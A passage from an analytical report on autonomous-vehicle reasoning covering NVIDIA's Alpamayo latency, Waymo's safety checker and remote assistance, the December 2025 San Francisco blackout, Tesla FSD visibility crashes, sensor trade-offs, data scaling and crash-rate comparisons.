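| Hardware | One H100 with 80 GB of memory, about 70 GiB in use at peak | DRIVE AGX Thor, a computer for cars |
| Reasoning | Written before the trajectory | Written only when needed |
| Time from camera image to trajectory | Not meant for use in the car | 160 to 190 milliseconds |

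The source for the running time is the AI-generated summary at the top of NVIDIA's 10 November post. That time depends on two optimisations, TensorRT and DFlash2. The design also includes a draft model, a small network that guesses several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them together instead of generating them one by one. This is a standard way to speed up a language model.

In 190 milliseconds a car travels 2.5 metres at 30 mph and 5.5 metres at 65 mph, before the brakes begin to act. That delay is short enough for most driving but would use up all the time in the first row of the table above. The range is also surprisingly narrow for a model that writes an explanation in only some scenes. If the range covers only scenes without an explanation, the delay in difficult scenes would be longer.

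NVIDIA says a key challenge is preserving the quality of reasoning and driving as the model shrinks. The 48.9% gain it reports for Edge came from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy the smaller model loses. To help preserve quality, NVIDIA built AlpaJudge, a model calibrated against human judgements. AlpaJudge picks out useful training examples, supplies rewards and grades the reasoning text, though those grades are only indirect evidence of how well the model drives.

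A direct measurement would run Super and Edge through the same closed-loop scenes twice. In the first run, the simulator would pause while each model computed, which would show how much ability the small model had lost. In the second, the simulated traffic would keep moving while the models computed. If Super drove better in the first run and Edge drove better in the second, a moving car could not use Super's advantage because Super takes too long to compute.

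### Waymo's fast models, slow model and checker

Waymo's design pairs a quick encoder for driving with a slower vision-language model for reasoning. It also trains large teacher models and uses them to produce efficient ones for the car. Waymo has replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models, and uses detailed maps partly to save computing time. If the map already contains the lanes and signs, the onboard computer can concentrate on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

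An independent layer then checks every trajectory the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Checking a path is much easier than finding a good one. Testing 50 points on a path against 100 objects takes 5,000 distance calculations, which a computer can do in well under a millisecond. Waymo's layer does more than calculate distances, because it is an AI system that uses reinforcement learning and a form of reasoning inspired by generative AI.

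A checker of this kind can stop a car from carrying out a bad plan, whichever model produced it, but it can't supply a good one. If it rejects every path through a junction, the car stays where it is. If it relies on the same list of objects as the planner, it will approve a path through something that perception missed. Traffic laws are harder to check than distances because the checker has to recognise that a law applies. Waymo had described this layer in 2025, but in January 2026 the Austin car still drove past the school bus after a remote agent gave it a wrong answer.

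### Remote staff as the slowest reasoner

When the onboard software has low confidence, vehicles in most driverless fleets can request help from a person over a mobile connection. This remote assistance is also a form of reasoning.

Seven companies described their remote staff to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. According to the letter from Aurora, a driverless-truck company, staff may give a truck information or advice but cannot drive it, and a truck that gets no answer will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo's staff answer questions, check whether a car is clean or occupied, and suggest paths around obstacles, though the car may reject their advice. The staff can't steer or brake, except with a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026,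 nobody had used that tool outside training.

Tesla gives its staff more power, letting them take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. In its letter, Tesla calls this a last resort for a car that is stopped or barely moving.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way connection delay of 150 milliseconds for remote assistance centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Most of the wait is for a person to look at the scene and answer, which Waymo says takes "a matter of seconds" on average. A car at 30 mph travels 67 metres in five seconds, so remote assistants can't help a moving car avoid a collision, and Waymo doesn't use them for that.

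The senator's office suggests that a slow connection may have contributed to the wrong answer about the school bus. This seems unlikely, because a bus keeps its stop arms out for far longer than a quarter of a second. The office also asks whether the agent held an American driving licence, since Waymo's staff in the Philippines need only a local one. However, the NTSB placed this agent in Michigan.

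On 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Rivers reports that the fleet had grown to 4,488 by November. With the same number of agents, each would serve 64 cars, but Waymo may have hired more.

All seven companies refused to say how often their cars request remote help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate. Waymo's figures do set an upper limit on how much human attention its cars receive. Seventy agents on duty around the clock supply about 42 million seconds of staff time a week, and the fleet drove over 4 million miles a week, so each mile received at most about 11 seconds. At an average of 15 mph a mile takes four minutes, so even if every agent were always busy, they would be attending to less than 5%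 of the driving time.

The number of requests is also a poor measure of how much the cars depend on people. Waymo says its cars sometimes ask for help even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the "vast majority" of requests themselves before anyone answers. A better measure would be how often an answer changed what the car did.

Motional offers a partial example of what such records could reveal. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, which Motional attributes to its cars' better lane changes and avoidance manoeuvres. Because these are shares rather than rates, growth in other kinds of request may also explain part of the fall. Still, the figures suggest that many requests that seemed to need human judgement arose because the planner had too few manoeuvres, as on interPlan.

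### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Drivers should treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop. Waymo's software included this rule and usually recognised dark signals. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

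But the cars sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explains that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

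Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo adds that some of the stops were not at dark signals and were due to ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour.

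The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports from a city hearing in March 2026 that "over 1500" robotaxis stalled. This figure appears to count stops rather than cars, because only 829 cars were there. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, which agrees with Waymo's percentage. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

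The cars generally did well on the three questions from the first section. They detected the dark signals, and a good action was available, which the software had often already identified. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure". However, the threshold for asking was part of the software, and it suited a small fleet on an ordinary day.

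### Why a small team works until requests arrive together

Suppose ten agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so the team can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day, an average of 12 requests arrive each minute. If they arrive independently, more than 20 arrive in only about one minute in 90, and the average wait for an agent is under a second.

Then the power fails and 50 requests arrive each minute. The queue grows by 30 a minute. If λ is the rate at which requests arrive, μ the rate at which the team can answer them and T the time since the surge began, a new request has to wait

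W = (λ − μ)T / μ

After ten minutes there are 300 cars in the queue, and the next one will wait (50 − 20) × 10 / 20 = 15 minutes. If requests then fall back to 12 a minute, the queue shrinks by only 8 cars a minute and takes another 37 minutes to clear. The day's average rate would rise only from 12 to about 12.3 requests a minute, so a manager planning staffing from daily averages would see almost no change.

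In practice, stalled cars make this worse by blocking each other. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that some of the robotaxis did this, so staff might have had to release particular cars first. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may clear a car that can't move because the one in front is still waiting. Waymo told the city hearing that it was creating a system to prioritize problems.

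Judging by Waymo's own numbers, the size of the team was probably only part of the problem. If all 70 agents had been free and had taken 30 seconds per request, they could have answered 140 requests a minute. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer and had happened within one hour, that would have been only 117 requests a minute. Something must have reduced the team's capacity or multiplied the requests. Waymo's system sends each request only to agents certified for that type, so far fewer than 70 people may have been eligible. Answers may also have taken longer in gridlocked streets, cars may have sent repeated requests, and staffing may have been lower in December than in February.

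Hiring enough people for the worst hour of the year would leave most of them idle the rest of the time. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it watches how busy its remote staff are and will call in more staff or run fewer robotaxis if necessary. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic signals, which should let it act sooner.

Waymo's other fix lets it mark a whole region as blacked out and pass that fact to every car there, which removes the reason to ask a person about each dark signal. Suppose that on an ordinary day 1 signal in 1,000 is dead, and that perception also reports 1 working signal in 1,000 as dark. When a car reports a dark signal, the chance that it is really dead is only about 50%, so asking a person makes sense. In a district where 90% of the signals have lost power, the same report is right more than 99.9% of the time. A car informed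 of the blackout can therefore go ahead on the same camera image that would otherwise justify asking. During the outage, each car handled its dark signal separately, although a person who had answered a few of these requests could have settled the rest.

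## Other explanations: sensors, training data and scale

A car may drive badly because its sensors missed something, or because its software was trained on few examples of the situation. To an observer, either can look like poor reasoning. The clearest evidence that sensing still limits some cars comes from a federal investigation of Tesla.

### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that relies on cameras alone. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD crashes in poor visibility. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, a step that Transport Topics says could provide the basis for a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

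NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect that glare, dust or something similar was impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

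A car can't reason about a vehicle it hasn't detected, but it can slow down when it can't see far ahead, as a human driver does with the sun in their eyes. Suppose dust cuts the distance at which the cameras can detect a stopped vehicle to 50 metres. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car can stop in time from about 55 mph. At 65 mph it needs 69 metres. It could avoid the crash by slowing to 55 mph, or with a radar that detects the vehicle from further away. If the car relies on its driver to brake, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the safe speed is only about 40 mph.

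The alleged defect NHTSA is investigating is FSD's failure to detect when its cameras are performing badly and to warn the driver. Detecting poor camera performance counts as reasoning in the sense used here, though a fairly simple measure of image quality might be enough to do it.

Tesla began work on a better degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla said that "direct photon-counting" had eliminated the problem of glare. If so, the cameras had already been recording enough information, and earlier software had failed to use it. That would be a perception fault that could be fixed without a new sensor.

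In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to finish eight of its answers, including the one on that document (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation.

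Nine crashes can't give a crash rate, and the true number may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. Senator Markey's office points out that a car may send Tesla no data if a crash disables its communications. Tesla's validation work in poor visibility, before and after it dropped radar, may be the most useful item in NHTSA's request because it could show what radar contributed.

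### Lidar, radar and maps

Waymo argued in August 2026 that cameras are not enough for safe driverless operation at scale. Its cars use lidar to measure shape and distance, cameras to capture signs and signal colours, and radar to measure speed and to detect objects through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo cites its 200 million miles as evidence, but its cars drove them with several kinds of sensor. The mileage therefore shows that the combination works, but not that cameras alone would have failed. A better test would be to rerun the recordings through software trained without lidar or radar and count the new failures.

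One argument for using only cameras is cost. A company that uses ordinary production cars can put far more of them on the road and record far more driving. The Chinese carmaker XPeng takes a similar approach. According to ifanr's *Robotaxi 即将开启无人运营、机器人脱稿演讲，小鹏科技日迎来了自己的「奇点时刻」* (2026), its robotaxi is built on standard car hardware without the costly sensors that other robotaxi companies add, and XPeng plans to begin trial operations with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of 2026.

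Another argument is that sensors can disagree. Suppose that in glare a camera misses one stopped vehicle in 10 and a radar misses one in 20, independently, and that each gives a false alarm once in 1,000 miles. A car that brakes when either reports an obstacle misses one vehicle in 200 but brakes for nothing twice as often as with one sensor. A car that brakes only when both report one has almost no false alarms but misses about one vehicle in seven, which is worse than the camera alone. The extra sensor is most useful if the software gives the radar more weight when the camera faces the sun, so adding hardware also adds an inference the software has to make.

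Maps raise a similar problem. Waymo treats its detailed maps as a prior, meaning what the car assumes before it looks, and says they are especially helpful in poor visibility. Suppose a tree half hides a stop sign, and the camera image is three times as likely if a sign is there as if it isn't. If one such junction in 20 has a sign, a car without a map should put the chance of a sign at 14%. If the car has a map that is right 99% of the time and shows a sign there, the chance rises to 99.7%.

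The same confidence does harm when the map is out of date. If a road crew removed the sign yesterday and the camera image favours "no sign" by ten to one, the car would still put the chance of a sign at 91%. An unnecessary stop is a minor problem. But if the map shows a lane as open and a crew has just closed it, the car will keep treating the lane as open until the cones provide strong evidence that it is closed.

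A map also reduces how much the car has to infer. A car with a map can look up which signal controls its lane, while a car without one has to work this out from the position of the signals and the road markings. Two cars that reason equally well could therefore make different numbers of reasoning errors.

If sensing is the main limit, a car's failures should be concentrated in fog, glare and darkness, and adding the missed object to its input should prevent them. If reasoning is the main limit, failures should also occur in clear weather, around police officers, closed lanes and school buses. Tesla's nine crashes fit the sensing pattern, and most of Waymo's recalls fit the reasoning pattern. But NHTSA chose the Tesla crashes because visibility was poor, so they can't show what share of all FSD failures sensing causes. The main limit probably does differ between the fleets, because improving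 the sensing of a car that already has lidar and radar should prevent fewer failures than the same improvement would in a car that has only cameras.

### What more recorded driving improves

Too little training data may limit driving software more than weak reasoning does. To test how much a network gains from more driving data, Naumann and colleagues trained a simple end-to-end model, which generated no reasoning text, on ten datasets from NVIDIA's own recordings. Each dataset was twice as large as the one before, from 16 hours to 8,192 hours, and the largest covered more than 400,000 km in over ten countries. The network received one front-camera image, the car's current motion and the next manoeuvre, and predicted the car's path for the next three seconds. The test recordings came from different areas than the training data, so the network could not score well by memorising streets.

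For lane keeping and lane changes, the error at the end of the path followed

error = ε∞ + βxᶜ

where x is the number of hours and c is negative. The second term shrinks as data grows, and ε∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Turning followed a slightly different curve. In this table, the falls over the whole range come from the fitted curves.

| Manoeuvre | Share of the data | Fall in error, 16 to 8,192 hours | Error at 8,192 hours | Fall from the last doubling |
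|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 42% | 0.88 m | 2.5% |
| Turning | 5.2% | 41% | 1.73 m | 3.5% |
| Lane changes | 3.0% | 30% | 1.54 m | 2.5% |

Lane keeping improved most. Turning improved steadily up to the largest dataset and appears to level off beyond it, while lane changes showed diminishing returns earlier. Lane changes depend more on other drivers than lane keeping does, so we would expect roughly this pattern if missing reasoning were the problem. But lane changes were also the rarest manoeuvre, making up only about 250 of the 8,192 hours.

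The levelling-off came partly from the network being too small to use the data. A network with a larger image encoder matched the smaller one's best result on lane changes with only 1,815 hours of data, 78% less than the smaller network needed. For lane keeping, it needed 64% less. Adding left and right cameras at 512 hours of data also reduced the error in turns and lane changes by 4 to 5%, but made almost no difference to lane keeping.

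Each further improvement requires much more data of the same kind. Naumann and colleagues estimate that the smaller network would need about 4,000 more hours to improve by 1%, 29,000 to improve by 3% and 273,000, or 31 years of continuous driving, to improve by 5%. On their fitted curve, even unlimited data would reduce the error by only about 7%. These estimates are probably optimistic, because an earlier version of the curve predicted that a result would take 4,793 hours when it took 8,192.

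When the networks drove in simulation, more data stopped helping much sooner. The test used two motorway scenarios with little traffic and measured how far the car went before leaving the road. That distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at around 1 km. Altering the training images to suit the simulator didn't help, and neither did a larger planning module.

A car that leaves an almost empty motorway every kilometre needs practice at recovering from its own small errors more than it needs a better understanding of people. Recordings of good human drivers rarely contain such recoveries, so Naumann and colleagues recommend adding examples of them or training in closed loop. Alpamayo 2 Edge improved with reinforcement learning in simulation, which fits that advice, although Edge is a reasoning model and was already much larger.

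Neither set of scores says much about rare situations, which barely affect an average.

### Learning to drive without reasoning in words

People do most of their driving without putting it into words, and a network with enough experience might do the same. Waymo makes part of this argument when it writes that fewer, larger models let the data, "rather than brittle human priors", determine what is relevant. It expects such models to develop complex reasoning abilities and to benefit from the scaling laws behind large language models, but it gives no scaling curves for driving.

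A short explanation in words also carries little information. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a 40-token explanation holds at most about 660 bits. That is enough for "yield to the cyclist on the right" but not for the exact shape of a gap in traffic. This is a serious objection to designs whose planner receives only the text, but a weaker one to Alpamayo, whose decoder also has access to the camera images.

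Companies disagree more about how a car should reason than about whether it should. According to ifanr, XPeng's newest architecture has a "System 2" for reasoning, a "System 1" for movement and a very fast "System 0" for instinctive reactions. Tesla has also promised reasoning. Either company's cars may reason without writing out sentences, since OneVL's results on NAVSIM suggest that internal vectors can do the same job.

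The usual reply, that nobody can collect every rare event, is weaker for larger fleets. Suppose a network needs 1,000 examples of an event that happens once in a million miles. A robotaxi fleet driving 4 million miles a week would need about five years to record them. If the 3.2 million Teslas in NHTSA's investigation each drove 12,000 miles a year, they would encounter 1,000 such events in about ten days. For an event that happens once in a billion miles, they would need about 26 years. The company must also recognise the event to save the recording, and it needs examples in which the driver handled it well.

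A company can estimate how much it has yet to encounter with a formula from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is roughly

(kinds seen exactly once) / (all events seen)

If a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events and 500 of them are the only one of their kind, about 5% of future unusual events will be of a kind it has never recorded. Collecting more data may be enough if that share falls quickly as the fleet drives, but if it barely falls, the software has to handle situations it hasn't encountered. The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts events into kinds. For example, an officer in a raincoat counts as a new kind only if the raincoat causes the software to mishandle the scene.

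Simulation offers another way to gain experience. Waymo says it is impossible to find every rare case on the road, and uses closed-loop simulation to find some of them first. An AI "critic" searches for poor driving in millions of road miles a week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. In simulation, reinforcement learning can repeat a rare event thousands of times with small changes. But a person or a model has to generate the event, and simulated people have to respond as real ones would. Software trained on lane closures marked by cones may still respond wrongly when police cars weave across a motorway.

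An engineer could distinguish missing experience from missing reasoning by testing a network on a new combination of familiar situations. The training data would include many red lights and many officers directing traffic, but no scene in which an officer overrides a red light. The network should pass a test on that scene if it has learned that an officer's instruction takes precedence, and fail if it has only learned responses to similar scenes. If it begins to pass after more training on the two situations separately, it has learned this piece of reasoning from data, without an added explicit reasoning step. PlanT 2.0, which swerved for cones in the wrong lane, had not learned this kind of rule even though it was given perfect object positions.

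### Safer than people on average

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes on surface streets with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

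For serious crashes, this means about 3 where the benchmark predicts 58.

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human crashes from police records. It excludes freeways and adjusts the human benchmark to match where in each city its cars drive. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate to include them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and the human drivers include drunk and tired ones.

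Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion with another method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read descriptions of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, perhaps partly because the study compared Waymo with human drivers across each whole urban area without adjusting for how much Waymo drives in the busiest parts.

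The mileage in both studies comes from Waymo, because companies don't have to report it. Tesla says its robotaxis have driven more than 10 million miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total includes supervised driving. Even if it doesn't, human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin would average only 1.7 serious crashes over 10 million miles and would have none about 18% of the time, so a record of no serious crashes would so far be weak evidence that the robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

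A fleet can crash much less than people do and still be limited by its reasoning. Suppose human drivers have 3.6 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary situations, many of them due to distraction, speed or alcohol, and 0.2 in unusual ones, while a robotaxi fleet has 0.3 in ordinary situations and 0.4 in unusual ones. The fleet's total is 82% lower, but it has twice as many crashes as humans in unusual situations, and more than half of its crashes happen there.

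Waymo's real crashes probably do not divide this way. Its roughly 180 injury crashes include 88 front-to-rear collisions with another vehicle. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead at a rate 91% lower than human drivers did, but was hit from behind at a rate only 40% lower. So in many of the crashes Waymo still has, another driver probably hit the Waymo. Better reasoning could prevent these only if the Waymo had stopped unexpectedly or without good cause.

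Waymo's airbag-crash rate has also fallen over time. Its page lists 34 such crashes in an earlier total of 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. In the roughly 200 million miles since then, there were about 46 more, or 0.23 per million. Experience may be one cause, but Waymo also changed its software and added new cities, so the drop doesn't show which part of the stack improved.

### What crash rates leave out

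Most of the failures that suggest poor reasoning, such as passing a stopped school bus, entering a closed lane or waiting for minutes at a dark signal, involve no collision and so don't count toward Waymo's crash rate. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the data companies must report to the federal government. A patient's condition may worsen during the delay, but a crash database would not link that harm to the car.

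The comparison also leaves out some crashes that a driverless car may help to cause. Waymo counts only crashes that involved contact with its vehicle, because police records don't list vehicles that made no contact. If a driver swerves around a stalled Waymo and hits a cyclist, the crash would not count against Waymo, though the company may still have to report it to NHTSA. The rule is fair for comparing crash rates, since the human benchmark leaves out such crashes too. But robotaxis may stop in odd places more often than people do, in which case the comparison would miss more of the harm they cause than of the harm human drivers cause.

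Waymo's published comparison also leaves out freeways, so a crash in a closed freeway lane would not affect it. To find out whether reasoning is improving, we would need rates per encounter, such as how often the car obeys an officer or makes way for an ambulance when it has to. Answers to NHTSA's questions about school buses would let us calculate one such rate. Waymo's sensors probably record most of these encounters.
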